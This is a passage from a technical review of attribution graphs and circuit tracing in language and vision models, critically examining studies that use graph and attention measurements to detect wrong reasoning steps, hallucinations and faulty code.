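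The last step is pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by influence, keep those that together account for about 80% of it, and prune the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The researchers say they chose the thresholds by hand.

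Like the cut-offs in activation graphs, pruning can remove nodes that are individually weak but matter together. It can also keep features that cancel each other out, because the influence calculation ignores signs. People then label the surviving features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones into "supernodes", such as a group of three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

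### Routes without transcoders

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take over 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds graphs from the model's own parts instead. Each node is the residual stream at one position and layer. The edges are the operations that add to it: attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block), MLP blocks, and the residual connection that carries the previous total forward.

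If several vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, Ferrando and Voita judge each by how close it is to the total:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The bars mean the sum of absolute values. The importance of an edge is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. Suppose (3, 2) and (1, 0) add up to (4, 2). The total has a length of 6, and the two vectors are 1 and 5 away from it. Their proximities are 5 and 1, so their importances are 83% and 17%. A vector that points against the total gets zero importance, so, like the effective path in image networks, this method ignores contributions that reduce the result.

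The search starts at the top of the final position, keeps every incoming edge above a threshold, and repeats from the nodes it reaches. It needs only one forward pass, and took 5 seconds for 50 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on activation patching. The routes it found included most of the attention heads identified by patching, along with others that seem important for almost any text.

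An information flow route can show that an attention head carried something from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not what it carried. An attribution graph labels the content but depends on a trained substitute. Both kinds of graph treat attention patterns as given.

Ferrando and Voita also looked for typical routes in Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the input token was a function word, such as a preposition, they could infer its part of speech fairly accurately from the importance of each component. The routes for nouns, verbs and other content words were mostly mixed together. The typical routes they found depended more on the token the model was reading than on the one it would predict.

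Ferrando and Voita also found a very unusual route at the first full stop in a text. There, the residual stream passed through most layers almost unchanged, and the attention and MLP blocks added close to nothing. At later positions, the model then treated the full stop much like the start-of-text marker. This happened even when the full stop was part of "St. Thomas". They left open whether this route ever causes mistakes, but nearly every text has a first full stop, so an unusual route should not automatically be treated as an error.

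### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or just associated Dallas with Austin.

The attribution graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for the word "capital" and for naming a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin".

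The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They labeled and grouped the features before the tests, then set each group's activation to a negative multiple of its original value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

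The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had used only a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

These tests are weaker than they first appear, however. Some direct effects on later features must agree with the graph because of how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the final answer. The need for negative values is also a concern. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often had too little effect, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

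Their arithmetic example had more mixed results. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one route for the last digit and others for the sum's approximate size. When they suppressed features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they suppressed features for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have produced 92. The interventions confirmed that the routes were largely separate, but the graph didn't predict every answer.

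Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a sharper test for indirect routes. Qwen-3 models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a word such as "accountant". Boosting features for the later word made "an" more likely. When they froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker, so a large part of it must have passed through intermediate features.

### Automatic labels and pictures

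Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this instead. It described each feature from five texts that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. They tested it on graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. Labelling cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one.

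In a test comparing these groups with human ones, another language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a given group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but not that they are the right ones. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a model shortlist ten, of which they found two interesting.

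In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) label features by rules that anyone can check. They write four or five related prompts and record where each feature is most active. One feature peaked at the word "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In the other prompts it peaked on various small words just before "capital", so they labeled it "say capital".

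For Gemma-2-2B, the pruned Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the rules put 458 of them into eight groups. The groups had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a human version with 21 features. Birardi and Paulo then tried to replace one state with another, as in the California test, for every pair of states. These are the shares of attempts that produced the new state's capital:

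| Features changed | Success |
|---|---|
| The labelled groups | 72.8% |
| The most influential features, whatever their labels | 4.2% |
| Random features from the same layers | 0.7% |

The labelled groups benefited from a search for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair, but the random features had the same advantage, so the search alone can't explain the result. The method was less successful for other subjects, with a success rate of only 18.9% for the painters of famous paintings. The poor result for influential features matters for error detection because the highest-ranked nodes in a graph may mostly support the general kind of answer, rather than determine which answer the model gives.

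Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They studied Gemma-3-4B, which turns a picture into 256 image tokens and processes them together with text, and trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers. For a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the features for Mars and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. However, they ran their interventions on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the result is weaker evidence about the original model than the Sacramento test.

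They also traced a mistake about a hand with six fingers. Features for hands in general strongly activated features for "five" and overwhelmed those for the digit 6. If this is right, the wrong answer came from the model's usual path for hands, just as the wolf on the lawn could follow the usual path for huskies. But this is only one example, and the researchers interpreted it by eye.

The pictures also made it harder to label features. Computing a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one processor, but collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step, rather than the entire generated picture.

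### What the graphs can miss

Freezing attention leaves some of the model's most important decisions out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features that were active after that option. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. If the model had attended to option A and answered 1776, its graph might have looked almost the same, with "A" in place of "B", and nothing in it would have marked the choice as wrong.

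Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A large share of error nodes would measure how unfamiliar the input is to the transcoder, not necessarily to the model, which responded well here by refusing.

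Features that stay off can also matter. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model may invent a fact about someone because these "can't answer" features were off when they should have been on. A standard attribution graph contains only active features, so it would omit them. Ameisen and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works when one already suspects what is missing.

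Even a graph with few errors may describe the wrong mechanism, because the replacement model can reach the same activations as the original model in a different way. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed much more after several layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful, but a long path is less trustworthy than a single edge.

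The choice of transcoder changes the route too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. A detector could therefore flag a prompt's route as unusual with one transcoder but not with another.

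Comparing graphs from different prompts is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Scoring these graphs by the share of features they have in common, as path similarity does with connections, could make two correct answers look very different even though the model had done much the same thing. Grouping features into supernodes may help, but the score would then depend on the grouping.

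Finally, many graphs don't lead to a clear explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. A study of errors that used only readable graphs would leave out most prompts, and there is no reason to assume that the model makes its mistakes on the prompts that remain.

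## Graph differences between right and wrong language-model answers

Without class paths to compare against, researchers trying to detect a language model's mistakes have mostly ignored what the features in its graphs mean. They instead train a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using general measurements of each graph, such as the number of nodes, how active they are and the length of its paths. This can work even if wrong answers are more typical than right ones.

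### Checking one step at a time

The most detailed test comes from Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on problems it solved by chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges each step separately:

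1. Train a transcoder for every MLP block. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active on a token.
2. When the model has finished writing a step, build an attribution graph for the token it would write next.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
4. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of measurements.
5. Give the list to a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

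The measurements belong to three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global | number of active features, nodes left after pruning, probability of the likeliest token, entropy of the output probabilities |
| Node | average influence, influence of error nodes, average and highest activation, number of features in each layer |
| Topological | share of possible edges that exist, edge weights, number of separate pieces, shortest path from a prompt token to the output |

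The model evaluated synthetic arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers and synthetic Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True". Each expression had three to ten operators. The model also answered school-level math word problems from GSM8K.

To label the synthetic steps, Zhao and colleagues asked a larger Llama model whether each step was correct. They also asked the original model for the simplified expression after each step and calculated whether its value had changed. They kept a step only if both checks agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's labels. They discarded everything after each solution's first wrong step, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation based on an earlier wrong number counts as correct.

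These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Wrong steps | CRV | Energy | Highest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% of 155,434 | 92.5% | 76.5% | 61.9% |
| Boolean | 0.2% of 126,624 | 75.9% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% of 8,737 | 70.2% | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Energy is a score computed from the logits, so it reflects their overall size, which the softmax probabilities don't. On each dataset, the better of the two scores shown was the best of the ten baselines.

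CRV clearly outperformed the probability baselines, but these are a weak measure of confidence because they use only the model's output at the last token of each step. If the model writes "5 + 9 = 15", it may have given 15 a low probability, but by the end of the step it is predicting a line break or the start of the next step. The probability of the wrong number would be a more natural warning sign.

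Most of the baselines were also untrained, whereas CRV learned from more than 100,000 labelled steps on each synthetic task. The two exceptions, classifiers trained on the model's activations averaged over each step, scored only 54% on arithmetic. On both Boolean logic and GSM8K, they worked best on the token embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them. That suggests the classifiers detected very little, perhaps because averaging over a step dilutes the signal from the one token that matters.

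### Which measurements revealed the errors

To find out what CRV relies on, Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic detector without each group of measurements in turn:

| Measurements used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| Without global | 89.6% | 44.5% |
| Without node | 88.3% | 49.1% |
| Without topological | 90.9% | 39.2% |

Most of the detector's success on arithmetic doesn't depend on the shape of the graph. It loses only 1.6 points without the topological features, which include path lengths and connections. Routes still matter indirectly, because a node's influence is summed over all its routes to the output.

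The global group includes the output's highest probability and entropy. Without it, the AUROC is still 89.6%, so CRV doesn't just measure uncertainty at the end of a step. But the groups overlap, so removing one doesn't remove all the information in it. For example, the share of possible edges that exist depends partly on the number of nodes. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well each group works alone. A classifier that used only the global measurements would have been a useful baseline, since most of them are easy to obtain.

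Another test by Zhao and colleagues raises a doubt about what the graphs detect. They built each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The arithmetic AUROC fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, still better than any baseline, and on GSM8K it didn't fall at all. These earlier graphs can't contain a record of how the model made the mistake, because it hadn't made it yet. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the graphs may contain signs of planning. The graphs may also reflect how hard the problem is.

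Difficulty varies in their data. The model solved 95% of the arithmetic problems with three operators but only 53% of those with ten. If each operator takes one step and mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the number of operators alone would detect wrong steps with an AUROC of about 60%. That is nearly as good as the highest token probability, but far below CRV. Zhao and colleagues also tested problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV still performed best at each level. Differences in difficulty between these levels therefore can't explain most of the result. A step's position within its problem could still help detection, because active features are counted over the whole text so far and their number grows with every step.

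The errors in the dataset may also be unusually clear. The model got roughly 9,000 of the 40,000 arithmetic problems wrong (about 23%), and each wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step. Yet the dataset has fewer than 2,000 wrong steps, so the rule that both checks must agree seems to have removed about four-fifths of the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is more likely to remove ambiguous errors.

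### Wrong steps that look typical

Zhao and colleagues compressed the graph measurements to two dimensions and found that the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider cloud of right ones. Some right steps occupied a region with no wrong ones. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if wrong answers took unusual paths, since their graphs should then lie at the edge of the collection. A detector that flagged every step far from the centre would mostly have flagged correct reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe many failures as "near misses" that are structurally similar to valid steps.

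A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that appear in the full set of measurements, and CRV did find differences. The right steps could also cover a wider area in the plot simply because there are more of them. GSM8K has about 14 right steps for every wrong one, and a larger group tends to spread more widely even if both groups follow the same pattern. Still, nothing here supports the idea that wrong steps take unusual paths, and CRV needed labelled errors to learn which typical-looking steps were likely to be wrong.

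### The same detector on other tasks

The errors that CRV learned to recognise were mostly specific to one task. Each row of this table is a detector, and each column a dataset on which Zhao and colleagues tested it:

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| Boolean | 69.6% | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 45.8% | 70.2% |
| All three | 90.5% | 65.2% | 70.6% |

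This is strong evidence against the claim that a departure learned from one kind of error can be used to detect other kinds. The word problems in GSM8K involve a lot of arithmetic, yet the arithmetic detector did worse on them than the energy score, which needs no training. Two of the results are below 50%.

Training on all three datasets largely solved the problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, though performance on Boolean logic fell by more than ten points. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each. Some of the failures may come from differences in format rather than in the errors. Word problems differ in length from arithmetic expressions, so a threshold for the number of active features that works on arithmetic could be far off on GSM8K. Rescaling the measurements for each dataset before testing the detector would show how much the format matters.

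### How many flags would be right

An AUROC of 92.5% isn't high enough to make CRV practical, because wrong steps are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, which is close to the real rate. At the threshold that catches 95 of them, CRV also flags 37% of the 9,900 right steps, or about 3,660, so only about one in 40 flagged steps is actually wrong.

Wrong steps are more common in GSM8K, but CRV is worse at distinguishing them from correct ones. To catch 95% of them, it has to flag about four out of five steps, and only one in 13 flagged steps is actually wrong. On Boolean logic, fewer than one in 400 flagged steps is wrong.

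A stricter threshold misses more errors but makes each flag more reliable. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises this trade-off by averaging precision, the share of flags that are right, across all levels of recall, the share of errors caught. CRV's AUPR was 28.9% on arithmetic, where guessing would give 1.2%, and 14.3% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 6.6%. CRV could therefore help someone decide which steps to check first, but its flags would be a poor reason to reject steps automatically.

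The AUPR also depends heavily on the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues replaced gradient boosting with a random forest, the AUROC on arithmetic barely changed, at 93.0%, but the AUPR rose to 43.7%. On GSM8K, logistic regression did better than both, with an AUROC of 73.8%.

CRV also takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate attribution graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a tool for studying errors, not as a practical detector.

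### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many language-model systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may still answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the right passage. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three collections of questions that require facts from several passages (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue). Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning and answers, and a Gemini model judged them.

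Guo and colleagues started from transcoder features but merged all the features at the same position in the text, so each node of the final graph is a token. They then compared six measurements. On all three collections, the graphs for right answers had these properties:

- a longer longest path
- more edges per node, and a larger share of the possible edges
- fewer groups of three nodes with no edges between them
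- more groups in which two nodes feed the same third node
- less influence concentrated in a single node, as measured by PageRank, a score originally designed for ranking web pages

Right answers also drew more on the middle layers, and wrong ones more on the early layers. A second model, Qwen3 8B, showed similar structural differences. Guo and colleagues conclude that right answers come from deeper and better distributed reasoning, while wrong ones rely on superficial matches between the question and the passages.

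Answer length could produce part of this pattern. Each token is a node, so a longer answer makes a larger graph. If each token influences only the next, the longest path has 9 edges in a chain of 10 tokens and 19 in a chain of 20. The highest PageRank also tends to be lower in the longer chain, because more nodes share the total. Wrong answers may well be shorter. In one example, the model is asked which role a singer played in a film, and it names the singer but stops before giving the role.

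Length can't easily explain every difference, though. Lengthening the chain from ten tokens to 20 halves its share of possible edges, from 10% to 5%, but the graphs for right answers had a larger share than those for wrong answers. Guo and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in depth would remain between answers of equal length.

The analysis also covered 667 questions whose prompts mixed relevant passages with irrelevant ones. In the first eight layers, more influence passed among the question's tokens when the answer was right, while for wrong answers more passed from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. This is more informative than a general difference in depth because it suggests that the model goes wrong by linking the question to a similar-looking passage before it has processed the question properly.

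Guo and colleagues trained a graph neural network to detect errors, using half of the graphs from each collection for training and the other half for testing. Its accuracy was 11.5% higher on average than that of a baseline that asked the language model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

This is a fairly weak test of the graphs. The network learned from labelled answers, but the baseline didn't. Guo and colleagues also don't compare the network with the probability of the answer's own tokens, or with a classifier that uses only the number of nodes. Right and wrong answers were equally common in the test, so the accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms the network would raise in normal use.

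### Lines of code

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied nearly the same method as CRV to computer programs, with one graph for each line. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote solutions to short programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, and GPT-4o labelled each line. These are the AUROCs:

| Language | Wrong lines | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
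| Python | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% | 53.2% and 55.4% |
| Java | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% | 58.7% and 62.2% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 57.1% and 59.3% |

He and colleagues conclude that errors in different languages share universal structural signs. The last column provides little support for this conclusion, since a detector trained on another language was at most five points better than the best baseline, and in one case it was worse.

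The results within each language have a more serious problem. GPT-4o was instructed to count every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. This makes later lines more likely to be counted as wrong. Suppose half of a set of ten-line programs are entirely right, and in the other half the first mistake is equally likely to be on any line. Then 27.5% of the lines are wrong, which is within the range of the real data, and predicting errors from the line number alone gives an AUROC of about 71%. That is almost as good as CodeCircuit's result on C++ and better than its result on Java.

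CodeCircuit could easily learn a line's position, since the number of active features grows with the length of the text. He et al. show that the number of active features differed between right and wrong lines by about half a standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 64%. The detector's score also rose with program length, from about 80% to nearly 92%, which He et al. attribute to richer internal activity. But position also becomes more informative if longer programs are less often entirely right. In the invented example, position reaches 83% if every program contains a mistake.

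CodeCircuit may still detect more than position. Comparing lines that have the same line number, or testing a baseline that uses only the line number, would show whether the graphs add information beyond position.

The plots also don't settle whether wrong answers take unusual paths. He and colleagues describe the lines for right answers as a dense group inside a wider spread of lines for wrong answers, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues saw in reasoning steps. By that description, the lines for wrong answers would be the more unusual ones. But He and colleagues also report a region that contains only lines for right answers, and they treat their plots as agreeing with the earlier ones.

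### Answers about pictures

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether hallucinations about pictures leave traces in attribution graphs. They used 150 answers from Gemma 3 4B, of which GPT-5 had labelled 50 correct and 100 hallucinated, and took five measurements of the paths behind each answer:

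| Measurement | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers between a path's ends | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Tokens between a path's ends | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The hallucinated answers depended slightly more on a few features, much as the wrong answers in the retrieval study depended more on a single node. But the hallucinated answers' paths were almost exactly as deep as the correct answers' paths, so depth doesn't seem to be a general sign of correctness. The clearest difference was the distance in tokens, but this could also result from shorter answers, whose words are closer to the picture and the question.

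A logistic regression on the five measurements had an AUROC of 68%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points because there were so few answers. Random guessing scored 55% in the same test instead of the expected 50%, which also shows how noisy the data is. Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't claim their detector can compete with methods based on the model's output.

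*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, by He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), instead uses co-activation graphs, which link neurons with correlated activations. Each neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token, so one picture and question provide enough values to calculate the correlations.

They trained a graph neural network to recognise hallucinations from these correlations in three models and compared it with two simple baselines:

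| Information used | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 50.0% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Average meaning of the words | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Co-activation graph | 78.9% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

These figures are accuracies. Length alone was useful for two of the three models, so it does need checking, but the graphs did much better than either length or average word meaning. The correlations therefore contain information about hallucinations that those baselines don't. It is less clear whether the graph itself matters, because there is no comparison with the output probabilities or the activations from which the correlations come. These graphs also don't show routes, so the result doesn't directly show whether wrong answers take unusual ones.

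### Graphs of attention

Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, but researchers can also build graphs from attention itself. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. Treating tokens as nodes and these weights as edges gives one graph per head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 graphs for each text. This method doesn't require transcoders.

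In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) use these graphs to detect programs that don't work. They hypothesize that a model makes more mistakes when the tokens of the code it writes attend too little to the prompt. They set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight, and treat the prompt as a single connected piece. Then they add the other edges from shortest to longest until every token of the code is connected to the prompt, directly or through other tokens. The main score is the total length of the edges that made these connections.

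Suppose the code has two tokens. The first token gives a weight of 0.6 to a prompt token, so it joins at a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second token gives 0.5 to the first token and 0.1 to the prompt, so it joins through the first token at a distance of 0.5. The total is 0.9. If the first token gave the prompt a weight of 0.2 instead, the total would be 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. CodeTD calculates this total for every head and divides it by the number of tokens. It then feeds the results to a classifier, along with scores for loops in the graph and each head's average self-attention.

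This experiment avoids several of the problems in the other studies. Voronkova and colleagues label programs by running functional tests instead of asking another model. They keep all solutions to the same problem together, so the classifier never trains on a problem that appears in the test. They also report how well length alone works. These are the AUROCs for programs written by DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on three collections of programming tasks:

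| Score | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 58.0% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| Length of the code | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| AttnLogDet | 78.8% | 77.3% | 67.5% |
| LapEigvals | 81.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| CodeTD | 86.4% | 81.2% | 69.2% |

Longer tasks and longer programs failed more often, but length explains only a small part of CodeTD's success. Confidence, measured as the average log probability of the program's tokens, was again a weak predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of 60.7% on MBPP and 50.1% on BigCodeBench. This baseline covers every token, so it is fairer than the one in the CRV experiments.

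CodeTD also transferred to other tasks to some extent. When Voronkova and colleagues trained it on HumanEval and tested it on MBPP, or the reverse, it did worse than on familiar tasks but usually better than the other attention-based detectors. This doesn't contradict CRV's poor transfer, because HumanEval and MBPP are more alike than arithmetic and word problems are.

The graph doesn't have to come from the model that wrote the program. Voronkova and colleagues gave finished programs to other models and used those models' attention graphs instead. Magicoder's graphs worked best for most of the models that wrote programs. A graph of one model reading a program can't show the path another model took to write it, so CodeTD may detect a mismatch between the task and the program rather than a fault in the writing process. Such a mismatch might be detectable in the graphs of any competent model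 that reads the program.

### A signature that changes with the model

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) looked in attention graphs for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through a single token. The study measured these with Forman–Ricci curvature, which compares an edge with the edges around it. A strongly negative value means much of the information depends on that edge. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B on factual questions.

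In the last layer of all four models, hallucinated answers tended to have lower curvature, which fits the idea of a bottleneck. Other differences depended on the model. In Phi-4 and Qwen3, tokens in hallucinated answers paid more attention to themselves. In Llama and Mistral, they generally paid less attention to themselves and spread their attention more widely. A rule that flags answers with high self-attention would suit Phi-4 and Qwen3 but would tend to flag correct answers in Llama and Mistral. A detector needs labelled examples from each model, or at least from similar ones.

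Curvature is slow to calculate on long texts, so the detector uses simpler measurements, including how much attention tokens give to other tokens instead of themselves and how evenly each head spreads its attention. Jalilifard and colleagues report that a linear classifier on these measurements outperformed one based on the graph's eigenvalues. The detector did worst on Qwen3, the largest model, perhaps because Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

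### What the edges add

Several detectors use a model's internal activity without measuring connections, so comparing them with graph-based detectors is a way to judge the value of a graph. One is AttnLogDet, a baseline for CodeTD that starts from the same attention weights. It takes the logarithm of the determinant, a number calculated from a square table, in this case the table of attention weights. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, all the weights on one side of the table's diagonal are zero, and the determinant is the product of the weights on the diagonal. Those are the weights that tokens give to themselves, so AttnLogDet ignores every edge between different tokens.

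It still came within eight points of CodeTD on HumanEval, four on MBPP and two on BigCodeBench. The connections seem to help, but most of the advantage over length and confidence did not depend on them. CRV showed a similar result on arithmetic, where removing the topological measurements reduced performance by only 1.6 points.

Another alternative, Chain-of-Embedding, follows how the model's hidden state changes from layer to layer. It has no edges between units, so it resembles the layer-wise feature paths used for images. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the better of its two versions scored 69.4% on arithmetic and 53.6% on GSM8K, well below CRV. But unlike CRV, Chain-of-Embedding isn't trained on labelled errors. Comparing CRV with a classifier trained on the same layer-by-layer changes would be fairer, and would show whether CRV's advantage comes from the graph or from the training.

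### When another model supplies the labels

Most of these studies use a language model to label answers as right or wrong, and its mistakes limit a detector's measured performance. If right and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 90%.

The effect is worse when errors are rare. In GSM8K, about 66 of every 1,000 steps are labelled wrong. If the judge labelled 3% of the right steps wrong, almost half of those 66 would actually be right. Zhao and colleagues reviewed some of the GSM8K labels by hand but give agreement figures only for the synthetic tasks. On those tasks, people agreed with the judge on 84.1% of steps and with each other on 87.3%. Most of the disagreements concerned steps after the first mistake, which the final dataset leaves out, so the remaining labels are probably more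 accurate than these figures suggest.

Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because a detector can learn them. Jalilifard and colleagues checked samples of GPT-4's labels by hand and found that 87% to 92% were correct, depending on the model that wrote the answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any detail in it was false, but GPT-4 sometimes accepted a mostly correct answer with an invented detail near the end. Long answers have more room for such details, so a detector trained on these labels could learn to treat some long, partly false answers as correct, and would score higher on the test for doing so.

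## Whether changing the path corrects the error

A detector can recognise wrong answers from their graphs even if nothing unusual in the graphs caused the mistakes. Unusual paths and wrong answers can occur together for at least three reasons. The path may cause the error, as when a model multiplies because a multiplication feature became active too early. A hard input may cause both. For example, blur in a photograph can weaken many of a network's usual features and hide the detail it needs. Or the tracing method may make an ordinary path look unusual. If a transcoder handles odd spelling badly, for instance, it fills the graph with error nodes whatever the model does.

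These explanations are hard to separate by observation, but they predict different results when researchers change the path:

| Explanation | Restore the usual path in a wrong answer | Impose the unusual path on a right answer | Trace the same answer with another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path causes the error | often corrects it | often spoils it | still looks unusual |
| A hard input causes both | leaves it wrong | leaves it right | still looks unusual |
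| The tracing method creates the appearance | no more effect than a random change | no more effect than a random change | looks less unusual, or not at all |

A hard input and an unusual path can both help explain the same error. The input may produce the unusual path, which then causes the error. In that case, restoring the usual path would still correct the answer.

### What a successful correction can show

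Changing an activation may correct the answer even when the error comes from another part of the network. The two-unit network wrongly labels the picture (2, 1.8) "right", with the left score 0.4 behind. Raising h₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 puts the left score 0.2 ahead and corrects the answer. But h₁ already had the correct value, and the extra activation only makes up for the bias towards "right".

Comparing h₁ with another unit wouldn't reveal this. Adding 0.2 to h₂ changes nothing, so h₁ would look like the specific cause of the error. Testing pictures that the network already labels correctly is more informative. Adding 0.2 to h₁ for every picture corrects over half of the network's errors without making any right answers wrong. Adding 0.4 corrects all the errors, so it would seem to work perfectly if tested only on wrong answers, but it makes the network answer "left" to everything and raises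 its error rate from about 10% to 50%.

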